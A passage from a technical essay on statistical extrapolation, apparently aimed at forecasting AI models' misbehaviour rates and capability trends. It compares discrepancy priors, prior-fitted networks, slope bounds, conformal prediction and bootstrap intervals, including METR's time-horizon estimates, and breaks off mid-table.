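where a straight line through the origin stands in for the simulator and δ is the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan found that ignoring the discrepancy could give biased and overconfident estimates and predictions. Adding a Gaussian process for it made predictions correct within the range of the data. They recovered the true parameter values, however, only when the prior for the discrepancy was realistic, and they argue on theoretical grounds that this is typical of the general problem.

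The data determine only the sum of the line and the discrepancy. In the running example, we could describe the trend between scores 1 and 9 as a line with a slope of 0.4 and no discrepancy, or as a line with a slope of 0.3 plus a discrepancy that rises by 0.1 per point. Both descriptions give the same curve through the nine points. But a discrepancy with a squared-exponential kernel fades to zero beyond the data. If it has faded by score 15, the second description gives a rate of 27% there, compared with 50% for the first.

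An analyst who only wants to predict at score 6 therefore doesn't need to divide the trend carefully between the two parts. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, likewise distinguishes interpolation, where discrepancy is easy to deal with, from extrapolation, where it is hugely important and needs care.

Realistic prior knowledge has to come from outside the nine points. MOGP Emulator's *Expert Assessment of Model Discrepancy* recommends asking experts for their subjective beliefs when there are too few observations to assess the discrepancy from data. For a physical simulator, an expert may know which process it leaves out and whether that process raises or lowers the result. In the slides' "simple machine" example, knowing that no machine is perfectly efficient would at least suggest the sign of the discrepancy. A straight line through misbehaviour rates leaves out nearly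 everything about how AI models come to misbehave, so an expert has much less knowledge to draw on, and even the sign is debatable.

### Learning from artificial curves

Where many completed curves of the same kind exist, they can supply the prior knowledge, as with neural scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's error changes as its size or training data grows. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves, then trained a neural network on 1.6 million of them. In each example, the network received the early part of a curve and predicted a probability distribution for the later part. The trained network can forecast a real curve in a single pass, without fitting a formula to it.

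This allows Bayesian statistics with a prior that nobody could write down as an equation, because the analyst only needs to be able to draw curves from it. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to what comes next, so its best possible prediction is the posterior prediction under the program's distribution of curves.

The program draws three types of curve:

- curves that fall throughout, following one of two formulas related to the power law
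- curves that fall throughout but have one to three breaks, at random places, where a new falling segment begins
- curves that fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent that researchers have observed in real neural networks

Lee and colleagues tested the network on 324 real curves. They compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many plausible sets of coefficients for a single formula, and ran MCMC with five different formulas. They also compared it with a deep-kernel Gaussian process, in which a neural network transforms the input before an ordinary kernel compares the points. The table gives each method's typical error in the logarithm of the prediction, followed by its average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual values. A higher log-likelihood is better.

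| Real curves | Trained network | Best MCMC result on each measure | Deep-kernel Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 0.028; 3.33 | 0.042; 3.02 | 0.197; −1.86 |
| 44 for translation and other language tasks | 0.019; 2.77 | 0.024; 2.53 | 0.067; 0.62 |
| 192 from a collection of large language models | 0.027; 2.79 | 0.042; 2.73 | 0.101; 0.10 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.034; 2.57 | 0.049; 1.25 | 0.143; −3.29 |

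An error of 0.028 means predictions were typically off by about 3%. The Gaussian process was off by about 20% on the same curves. On double descent, the network assigned nearly four times as much probability density to the actual values as the best MCMC method did. Increasing the number of MCMC samples up to 20-fold made little difference.

The Gaussian process, which had a flexible kernel, performed poorly because it had to learn what scaling curves generally look like from the few visible points of each curve. The network had learned this beforehand from artificial curves. Its advantage depends on those curves resembling real ones, and Lee and colleagues adjusted the program that generated them by hand until they did. If the real curves they looked at included some of the test curves, the results make the network look somewhat better than it is.

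Changes to the program also show how much the prior matters. Ruling out events that did happen lowered the network's log-likelihood much more than allowing for events that didn't. When the artificial curves had no breaks and never rose, the log-likelihood on double descent was 1.20. It increased to 2.12 with breaks and to 2.57 with rising segments as well. On the 44 language curves, which are mostly simple, the same additions lowered it from 2.92 to 2.77.

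The intervals were still far from perfect. Lee and colleagues compared each method's stated probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred. For the network, the average squared gap was between 0.05 and 0.11 across the four groups of curves, or a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points. Part of this may be chance, since points on the same curve tend to fall outside their intervals together. The network did best on three of the groups, but MCMC with one of the formulas did better on the image curves.

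### No breaks after the last falling segment

Lee and colleagues' choice of where the visible part of each artificial training curve could end matters more for extrapolation than any of these scores. When a curve fell throughout but had breaks, the visible part could end only in the last segment, after every break. In a double-descent curve, it could end only in the rising segment or the final falling one. The network therefore saw many rising trends that later turned down, but never a falling trend that broke after the visible part ended.

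They give the practical reason that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts very uncertain and their average accuracy poor. A rising error is different because, in past experience, it eventually falls again as developers use more computation.

The network's intervals are therefore conditional on no new break. Lee and colleagues show this on a real double-descent curve whose visible part was a single falling segment. The network predicted that the error would keep falling, but it rose. They count this as an unavoidable failure, since nothing in the visible part indicated the rise.

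Suppose a method's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time when a trend continues, but one trend in five breaks, and every break carries the curve outside the interval. Overall, the intervals then contain the true value 76% of the time. A forecaster scored on average accuracy may be right to leave breaks out, because narrow intervals score better on the four trends in five that continue. But for a risk estimate, a break towards more misbehaviour may matter most.

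A forecaster could put breaks back into the model by assuming that beyond score 9 the slope changes abruptly about once every ten points, by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.32 logits per point. This adds the same variance as a slope that wanders continuously with σ = 0.1 (0.09 at score 12 and 0.72 at score 15), but the distribution has a different form. There is a 55% chance of no break before score 15, in which case the curve stays on the line, and the remaining cases include some very large departures.

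The rate and size of the breaks would again be assumptions. Lee and colleagues could base their assumptions on hundreds of completed scaling curves, but nobody has a comparable collection showing how misbehaviour changes with capability. There is also no general rule that a rise in misbehaviour must eventually reverse.

### Bounds on the slope

A forecaster who does not trust any prior over curves can make a weaker assumption and get a range of values without probabilities. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope beyond the data stays between the lowest and highest slopes in the observed range.

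Suppose that the underlying curve in the running example has a logit of −2.4 at score 9 and that its slope between scores 1 and 9 varies from 0.2 to 0.6. At score 12, three points further on, its logit must lie between

−2.4 + 3 × 0.2 = −1.8 and −2.4 + 3 × 0.6 = −0.6

which gives a rate between 14% and 35%. At score 15 the same calculation gives 23% to 77%. These are bounds on the underlying rate, before the scatter of individual AI models.

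In general, the upper bound starts from a tested score, adds the steepest possible climb from there, and then takes the lowest result over all possible starting scores. The lower bound does the reverse. With a single input, the tightest bounds always come from starting at the edge of the data. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every curve that satisfies the assumption and matches the observed part lies between the bounds. They also prove that such curves can come arbitrarily close to either bound, so tightening the bounds would require further assumptions.

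The bounds widen beyond the data only to the extent that the slope of the observed curve has varied. If the curve is exactly straight, its lowest and highest slopes are equal, so the method gives a single line beyond the data, as a regression with known coefficients would.

An analyst could also limit a higher derivative, for example by assuming that the curvature, rather than the slope, stays within its observed range. This choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the slope in the running example rises steadily from 0.2 at score 1 to 0.6 at score 9, which gives a curve quite close to the quadratic fitted earlier. Its curvature is constant, so limiting the curvature to its observed range forces the same quadratic to continue indefinitely.

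| What stays within its observed range | Rate at score 12 | Rate at score 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in percentage points | 9–22% | 9–36% |
| Slope in logits | 14–35% | 23–77% |
| Curvature in logits | 41% | 89% |

All three rows start from the same curve, known perfectly between scores 1 and 9. At both scores, the rate in the last row is above the ranges in the other two rows. The meaning of "no more extreme than before" therefore depends on the feature chosen, since a curve can have an unprecedented slope even when its curvature is ordinary. The analyst has to decide which feature of the trend is likely to be stable and on which scale.

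### From bounds to prediction intervals

To include the scatter, Pfister and Bühlmann apply the bounds to quantiles rather than to the average. For a 95% interval, the analyst finds the lower bound of the curve below which 2.5% of AI models fall at each score, and the upper bound of the curve below which 97.5% fall. If both curves satisfy the assumption, the interval contains a new AI model's result with at least 95% probability at every score, including scores beyond the data.

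If the scatter in the running example is normal, with a known standard deviation of 0.5 logits at every score, the quantile curves lie 0.98 logits below and above the underlying curve. The interval is then 5.8% to 59% at score 12 and 10% to 90% at score 15. The regression interval was similar, at 5.5% to 61% for score 12 and 12% to 88% for score 15. Unlike the regression interval, these bounds would keep widening with distance even if we knew the curve perfectly up to score 9.

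In practice we don't know the curve, and slopes are much harder to estimate than levels. The difference between two neighbouring measured logits has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so in a set of nine AI models these differences would typically range from about −0.6 to 1.4 even if the true slope were always 0.4. Using those two extremes as limits on the slope would give bounds of 1.5% to 86% at score 12. Smoothing the data until only a straight line remains would give an interval with no width.

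Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the slopes by fitting small polynomials to groups of similar points, with a penalty on slopes that change abruptly. They then choose the smoothest fit that is not significantly worse than the original estimate. Their guarantee for estimated bounds holds only in the limit, as the data fill the observed range and the estimated curve and its derivatives converge to the true ones. Nine points are far from that limit, and estimating the slope of a 2.5% quantile would take far more data than estimating that of the average.

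They also use the bounds to measure how serious an extrapolation is. The extrapolation score is the gap between the upper and lower bounds divided by the residual standard deviation, and they advise caution when it exceeds 1. In the running example, it passes 1 at a capability score of 10.25 and reaches 2.4 at 12 and 4.8 at 15. Unlike leverage, the extrapolation score accounts for what the curve depends on. If training cost had no effect on misbehaviour, an AI model with an unprecedented training cost but a familiar capability score would have high leverage and an extrapolation score of zero.

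Predicting the middle of the range minimises the worst possible mean squared error. Here that gives 23% and 50%, the same as the straight line. The bounds don't show which values between them are more likely, so a calculation that needs a full distribution has to get it from another source. They are better suited to working backwards from a threshold. For the underlying rate to pass 50% at score 12, the logit would have to rise by 2.4 over three points, or 0.8 per point, which is twice the average slope in the data. Developers and evaluators can discuss whether that is plausible without agreeing on a prior.

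### When the curve jumps

Assumptions about slopes require a continuous curve. Suppose a developer introduces a new training method after score 9 that immediately raises the logit by 1.8, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's supply-chain tests. If the trend otherwise continues at 0.4 per point, the rate at score 12 is 65%, nearly twice the upper bound of 35%. Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge this limit explicitly, describing their assumption as the belief that nothing unexpected happens to the derivatives outside the observed range.

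A jump inside the data causes the opposite problem, an upper bound so high that it is almost useless. Suppose the same jump had occurred between scores 5 and 6, and the analyst had smoothed it into a steep stretch one point long. The highest observed slope would be 2.2 logits per point. Starting from −2.4 at score 9, the method would allow the curve to climb that steeply for all three points, so the upper bound at score 12 would be 98.5%. If the data contain no jumps, the bound still gives no protection against a later one.

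Treating jumps separately is more sensible. If we keep the slope between 0.2 and 0.6 and allow a single jump of up to 1.8 logits in either direction, the range at score 12 is 2.7% to 77%. The maximum jump size is another judgement, but it is an explicit number in the calculation, so others can dispute it.

### Disagreement as a function of distance

The bounds measure how far apart two curves can be at a new score if they agree everywhere in the data. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to text in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. They consider all pairs of language models in a given class that make identical predictions on every training text. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest disagreement between any such pair on any text within δ of the training data. They measure disagreement by total variation distance, the largest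 difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The definition, adapted from Shen and Meinshausen's work on regression, makes uncertainty an explicit function of the distance δ. Uncertainty is zero when δ is zero, and it never falls as δ increases. The second property follows from the definition alone, because a larger δ only adds texts on which two language models might disagree.

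In the running example, we measure disagreement in logits. Two curves with slopes between 0.2 and 0.6 that agree up to score 9 can be 0.4 logits apart at score 10, 1.2 at score 12 and 2.4 at score 15. If the curves are continuous but their slopes have no limit, they can differ by any amount at any score above 9. Straight lines can't differ at all, because two lines that agree on the observed range are the same line.

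So an extrapolation uncertainty of zero means only that everyone who accepts the assumption would make the same forecast, which could still be wrong. The same applies to the method that Cen and colleagues propose, which randomly alters a text, for example by inserting synonyms, before the language model predicts the next word. They prove that the uncertainty is zero at every distance if the alterations make each unfamiliar text indistinguishable from some familiar one. The model then makes the same prediction for both texts, which is good for the unfamiliar one only if the two really do have similar continuations. For misbehaviour, this would amount to giving an AI model with a score of 12 the same 8.3% forecast as one with a score of 9, without widening the interval.

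## Why do conformal and bootstrap intervals give no coverage beyond the data?

Two widely used methods, conformal prediction and the bootstrap, are useful inside the range of the data, but neither guarantees any coverage at score 12. Both seem to avoid the assumption that every interval so far has needed, about how the misbehaviour curve continues past score 9. Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any forecasting rule into an interval, and its proof of coverage holds for any shape of curve. The bootstrap refits a trend to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the forecast varies.

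### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that in one world the straight line continues, and every AI model with a score of 12 misbehaves in 23% of runs. A second world is identical up to a score of 9, but every AI model with a score of 12 misbehaves in 99% of runs. Evaluators who test nine AI models with scores from 1 to 9 would get any given set of results with the same probability in both worlds, so a method that calculates its interval from those results must behave identically in both. The regression interval of 5.5% to 61% contains the true rate in the first world but not in the second, and the data can't show which world we are in.

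We could have chosen any other rate for score 12. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage whichever rate we choose. Its interval must then contain 1% with a probability of at least 95%, because 1% might be the true rate, and the same holds for 99%. The interval misses each of these rates at most 5% of the time, so it contains both, and every rate in between, at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to 0.01% and 99.99%, and to any more extreme pair. The interval must therefore include every rate between 0% and 100% at least 90% of the time, which makes it unbounded in logits.

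So no finite interval can have guaranteed coverage outside the support unless we assume something about the curve there. More data from the same range or a better algorithm would not help, because the argument applies to any interval calculated from the data.

Guarantees that depend on an assumption are still possible. If the line really is straight and the errors are normal, the regression interval has exactly its stated coverage at score 12. Limits on the slope, like those of Pfister and Bühlmann, also exclude most of the troublesome worlds. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the worlds in its prior, though not in each one. A finite interval may still contain the truth, and some worlds may be more plausible than others. Only testing can show how often such intervals contain the truth in practice.

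Even inside the observed range, conformal prediction promises only marginal coverage, which is an average over the inputs that are likely to occur. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) cites proofs that no method can have exactly its stated coverage at every individual input with a finite sample and no assumptions about the data. If capability scores can take any value, a new AI model's score, such as 6.37, will probably match none in the data.

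### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version of the method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Fit any forecasting rule to half of the data.
2. Use the rule to predict the other half, called the calibration points, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the m calibration errors and find the k-th smallest. For a 95% interval, k is 0.95(m + 1), rounded up.
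4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

To prove the guarantee, we rank the new AI model's error together with the m calibration errors. Suppose that these m + 1 errors are exchangeable and that no two are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to m + 1, so its rank is k or lower with probability k/(m + 1). Its rank is k or lower exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error, which is also when the new result lies inside the interval. The interval's coverage is therefore k/(m + 1), which is at least 95% because of how we chose k.

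The proof doesn't require an accurate forecasting rule. A poor rule makes large errors on the calibration points, so the interval is wide.

However, k can't be larger than m, because there are only m errors. With 19 calibration points, the largest error gives coverage of 19/20, or 95%. With 18 points it gives 18/19, or 94.7%, so a 95% interval would have to be infinite. With the nine invented AI models, coverage can be at most 9/10, or 90%, even for a new AI model in the middle of the range. Reaching 90% requires a line from some other source, so that all nine can be calibration points. If we used five to fit the line and four to calibrate it, the limit would be 80%.

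Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. It adds each possible result for the new AI model to the data, refits the line, and keeps the result if its error is not unusually large compared with the others. With nine AI models, the highest coverage it can guarantee with a finite interval is still 90%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an analyst might have drawn. With 19 calibration points, there is a 14% chance that all the errors fall among the smallest 90% of possible errors, in which case the interval contains fewer than 90% of new results. With large calibration sets the shortfall is usually small, but actual coverage is still below the stated level about half the time, as Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

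### The same width at every distance

Step 4 uses the same error for every input, so the interval is as wide in logits at score 15 as at score 5. If an analyst knew the line in advance and used all nine AI models for calibration, the largest of the nine errors would typically be about 0.9 logits, given a standard deviation of 0.5. The 90% interval would be 0.7% to 4.3% at score 5, 11% to 43% at score 12, and 29% to 71% at score 15. By contrast, the half-width of a 90% regression interval grows from 1.0 logits at score 5 to 1.6 at score 15.

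Analysts can make the width vary by measuring errors differently. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of error measure the most important decision in using the method. For example, dividing each error by the square-root term in the regression formula would make the conformal interval widen with distance just as the regression interval does. But the extra width at score 12 would come from the regression formula, which assumes a straight line. The rank argument would still apply only to AI models that are exchangeable with the calibration points.

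An AI model with a score of 12 is not exchangeable with the models in the data. If ten AI models were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the newest would have it one time in ten. But capability tends to rise, so the newest model has the highest score much more often than that. Exchangeability also fails because the forecaster chose a score of 12 for being higher than all the observed scores.

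Even if exchangeability held, the guarantee would not protect against errors at the top of the range. A 90% interval can miss one new AI model in ten. It could miss every time the new model had the highest score, never miss otherwise, and still have 90% coverage. This could happen if a forecasting rule were accurate up to the highest score in the data and badly wrong beyond it. Gibbs and colleagues describe a similar risk in drug discovery, where an interval can have the right coverage overall while understating the uncertainty about the most promising compounds.

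### Reweighting the errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted the method to new inputs that follow a different distribution from the old ones. They assume that the relationship between input and result stays the same, and they weight each calibration error by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = density of x among new cases / density of x among old cases

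An AI model whose score is three times as common among new cases as among old ones therefore counts three times. The new AI model also has a weight, w(x₀), and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. For a 95% interval, the analyst adds up the weights from the smallest error upwards until they reach 95% of the total, and uses the error at that point as the half-width.

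Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and repeated this for 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of the results on average when the test points resembled the calibration points. When they resampled the test points to favour low sound frequencies and high values of a thickness measurement, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting the errors by the true likelihood ratio brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more between splits than it had without the shift, because a few heavily weighted errors determined much of the result. All the resampled points came from the original data, so the experiment did not test extrapolation.

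To see what happens as the overlap shrinks, suppose the running example is larger and evaluators have 90 AI models for calibration, ten at each score from 1 to 9.

| Scores of new AI models | Calibration points with any weight | Their share of the total weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, equally often | 90 | 90/91 = 98.9% | finite |
| 8 or 9, equally often | 20 | 20/21 = 95.2% | finite |
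| always 9 | 10 | 10/11 = 90.9% | infinite |
| always 12 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

In the last row, all the weight belongs to the new AI model's unknown error, so the interval is infinite at any level of coverage. The likelihood ratio is undefined at score 12, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that any set of inputs with positive probability among new cases also have positive probability among old cases. The infinite interval is still correct, because by the two-worlds argument no narrower interval could guarantee coverage.

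Gibbs and colleagues extend conformal prediction to many possible shifts at once, but they define a shift as a reweighting of the old distribution. That distribution has zero density at score 12, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, so none of these shifts can put any probability there.

Pournaderi's analysis shows that calibration data can lose much of their value while the old and new cases still overlap. If the likelihood ratio between new and old cases can be as high as B, m calibration points are worth only about m/B in the worst case. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old cases and 1% of the new ones, which gives a ratio of about 21. If all the new cases came from that subgroup, the ratio would be 2,000, and 2,000 calibration points would be worth about as much as one.

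Analysts usually have to estimate the likelihood ratio, and the estimate can hide a lack of overlap between old and new scores. Suppose they have 900 old AI models, 100 at each score from 1 to 9. They fit a normal distribution to these scores and use another of the same width, centred on 9, for the scores they expect from new models. A normal distribution gives some density to every score, so the estimated ratio at score 12 is finite even though no old model scored above 9. A new model scoring 12 gets only 2.7% of the total weight, so the software returns a finite 95% interval. That interval depends on the assumption that the tail of a normal distribution describes AI models nobody has observed.

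Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relationship between score and misbehavior. If a new training method makes AI models misbehave more at every score, the intervals will be wrong even for a new AI model with a score of 7, however accurate the weights are.

### When exchangeability nearly holds

Barber and colleagues (2023) calculated how much coverage an interval can lose when exchangeability fails. The analyst fixes the weight of each calibration point in advance, perhaps giving more to recent AI models. The loss of coverage is then at most

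Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of the weight on point i. The quantity dᵢ compares the distribution of all the errors with their distribution after we swap error i and the new AI model's error. It is a total variation distance, the measure that Cen and colleagues used for disagreement between language models, so it ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1, when the two cases are always distinguishable.

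Suppose an analyst has many calibration points, whose errors around a fixed line are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The new AI model's error has the same spread, but its average is some distance from the line. The two larger distances in the table are the gaps between the line and the quadratic at scores 12 and 15.

| Average distance from the line (logits) | Coverage that the bound guarantees | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
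|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 92% |
| 1.27 | 2% | 28% |
| 2.8 | none | 0.01% |

The bound is conservative for small shifts and nearly useless for large ones. To use it, a forecaster has to know how the errors at score 12 differ from those up to score 9, which the data don't show. The bound is more helpful for slow drift within the observed range, where an analyst can compare recent errors with older ones.

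### Learning from misses

Adaptive conformal inference, a method introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), doesn't assume exchangeability. It makes a sequence of predictions and adjusts the width after each outcome. If α is the intended share of misses, the share that the method aims for at step t changes according to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 1.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. Starting from 5%, three misses in a row push αₜ below zero, and the interval then becomes infinite and can't miss.

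The method's guarantee follows from these adjustments to αₜ. An infinite interval can't miss and an empty one always does, so αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Each miss lowers αₜ 19 times as much as a success raises it, so a long sequence must contain about 19 successes for every miss. After T predictions, the share of misses is within 48.5/T of 5%, whatever the data.

The forecaster needs 970 outcomes for this limit to come within 5 percentage points of the target. With nine outcomes, the limit allows any share of misses from 0% to 100%. A larger step size would reach the target sooner, but the interval's width would change more sharply after each outcome.

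The guarantee also applies to the whole record and doesn't give the probability that the next interval will contain the outcome. If the intervals missed at every large jump in capability and were very wide in between, coverage over the record could still be 95%. A forecaster could even meet the target by giving an infinite interval 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise. The method can adjust to the first AI model with a score of 12 only after evaluators have tested it, which is too late for a forecast meant to inform a decision about whether to build or release it.

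### What the bootstrap resamples

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if we collected the data again. A computer program draws nine AI models at random from the original nine, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It fits a line to this resample and records the prediction at score 12. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the predictions forms the interval.

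No resample contains a score above 9, and 35% of them don't contain score 9 either, because each of the nine draws misses the top AI model with a probability of 8/9, and (8/9)⁹ is 35%. In about 10% of the resamples, the highest score is 7 or lower, so the prediction at score 12 is even further beyond the data.

The refitted lines spread out with distance because each has a slightly different slope. The spread is roughly what the regression formula gives without the 1 under the square root, so it covers only the uncertainty in the two coefficients. The table compares approximate half-widths, in logits, for 90% intervals.

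| Capability score | Bootstrap interval for the line | Split conformal interval | Regression prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.32 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 1.58 |

To build a prediction interval for an individual AI model, an analyst can add a randomly chosen residual to each bootstrap prediction. This interval is similar to the regression interval but typically somewhat narrower with so few AI models, because residuals from a fitted line tend to be smaller than the true errors.

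Every bootstrap curve here is a straight line because the analyst chose to fit straight lines. Raising the number of resamples from 10,000 to a million would locate the ends of the interval more precisely, but the extra curves would also be straight. Fitting quadratics to the same nine AI models would give an interval about four times as wide at score 15.

The choice of shape matters just as much for real data. Early data barely constrain the ceiling of an S-curve, as METR also warns, so bootstrapped S-curves would spread very widely, while exponential curves fitted to the same resamples might stay close together. A program could fit several shapes to each resample and keep the one that fits best. The intervals would then reflect some uncertainty about the shape, but only among the shapes the analyst listed.

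### METR's intervals for present AI models

METR's time-horizon estimates are a prominent use of the bootstrap in AI forecasting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 resamples drawn at three levels: families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then an AI model's separate runs on each task. This resampling measures how much a horizon depends on the tasks METR happened to use and on luck in individual runs. Every resample includes the same AI models.

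For an existing AI model, the interval is a range of results METR might have got with other tasks of the same kind. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

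Adding tasks can narrow such an interval. Later that month, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and resampling the tasks does not account for errors in their estimated lengths.

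The bootstrap also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, much as conformal prediction does for calibration points. When METR expanded its task suite, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That was just below the old 95% interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

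A few tasks can have a large effect on the estimated horizons of the strongest AI models. In its later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

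The errors for different AI models are also correlated. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon at once, which moves the whole trend up without changing its slope much, so they are more confident about the growth rate than about any single horizon. METR's current method resamples separately for each AI model, so its published intervals don't show this correlation. A forecaster who treated the errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the slope and understate it in the overall level.

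### METR's extrapolated dates

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR estimates horizons without using release dates. METR uses the dates only afterward, to fit a trend line through the estimates.

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They then asked when it would reach one month of human work, or 167 hours. To see how much the answer depended on the data, they made 10,000 random changes for each of several sources of error:

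- the choice of tasks, runs and AI models
- the weighting of tasks and other settings of the fit
- noise in the human completion times

Combining these sources gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029.

The date when AI reaches a one-month horizon depends much more on the growth rate than on the present level. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month, and at the past rate those doublings would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. The interval is only about two years wide because the analysis gives a low probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months.

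Resampling shows how precisely the data determine the past growth rate, but not whether that rate will change. In the caption to their chart of dates, Kwa and colleagues say that the analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and external validity (whether results on these tasks carry over to real work), and that these two omissions account for most of their uncertainty. In an appendix, they suggest that a prediction interval for a long-term forecast might need to be much wider, but they did not try to calculate one.

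They discuss what might change the trend. Training AI models to carry out long sequences of actions could keep speeding up growth, or it could have been a one-time gain. Limits on computing power could slow growth, and AI systems that do AI research could accelerate it. All of these possibilities are equally consistent with the horizons measured up to early 2025, so resampling those horizons cannot distinguish between them.

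Even the choice of past data changed the forecast substantially. When Kwa and colleagues used only the trend from 2024 to 2025, which rested on six AI models, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, before the start of their main 80% interval. By January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, eight doublings take two years instead of 4.8. The new estimate is consistent with the earlier interval of 171 to 249 days, which was for the average rate since 2019. METR still put that average at 196 days.

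Other forecasters resample the AI models instead of the tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, uses 10,000 such resamples to estimate when the trend will reach a workday, a week, a month and a year. It describes its ranges as covering variation across the selected AI models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and its dates assume that the trend continues. The analysis also omits AI models with horizons above 16 hours, so it must extrapolate further.

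A forecaster who wants the interval to include a change in the growth rate has to decide how large a change is plausible. If the future doubling time could be anywhere from half to twice the past one, the eight doublings after o1's release in December 2024 would take between 2.4 and 9.6 years. A one-month horizon would then arrive between spring 2027 and summer 2034, a range more than three times as wide as the one from resampling.

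## How often do such intervals contain the truth when tested?

Researchers can measure coverage beyond the data by hiding the far end of a data set, fitting a method to the rest, and counting how many hidden values fall inside its intervals. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, did this for 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. They separated training data from test data in three ways:

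- within the distribution, where both are random samples from the same range
- soft shift, where the ranges overlap but most test points lie towards one end
- hard shift, where the test data come from conditions that the training data barely cover or miss entirely

Five of the hard shifts are extrapolations. In one, the training data for concrete stop at an age of 28 days, and all the test specimens are older. The other four extend to buildings with more glass, hotter weather at a power station, faster yachts and faster ships. In the remaining two data sets, the inputs resemble the training data but their relationship to the outcome changes. Jet engines develop a second kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December is tested through the winter.

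All the intervals were meant to have 95% coverage. Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the training data, as a real forecaster would have to. The table gives average coverage over the seven data sets and the average width under hard shift as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Within the distribution | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
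| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Neural network with random units switched off (dropout) | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles with conformal calibration | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
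| Split conformal prediction on boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Neural network that predicts quantiles | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
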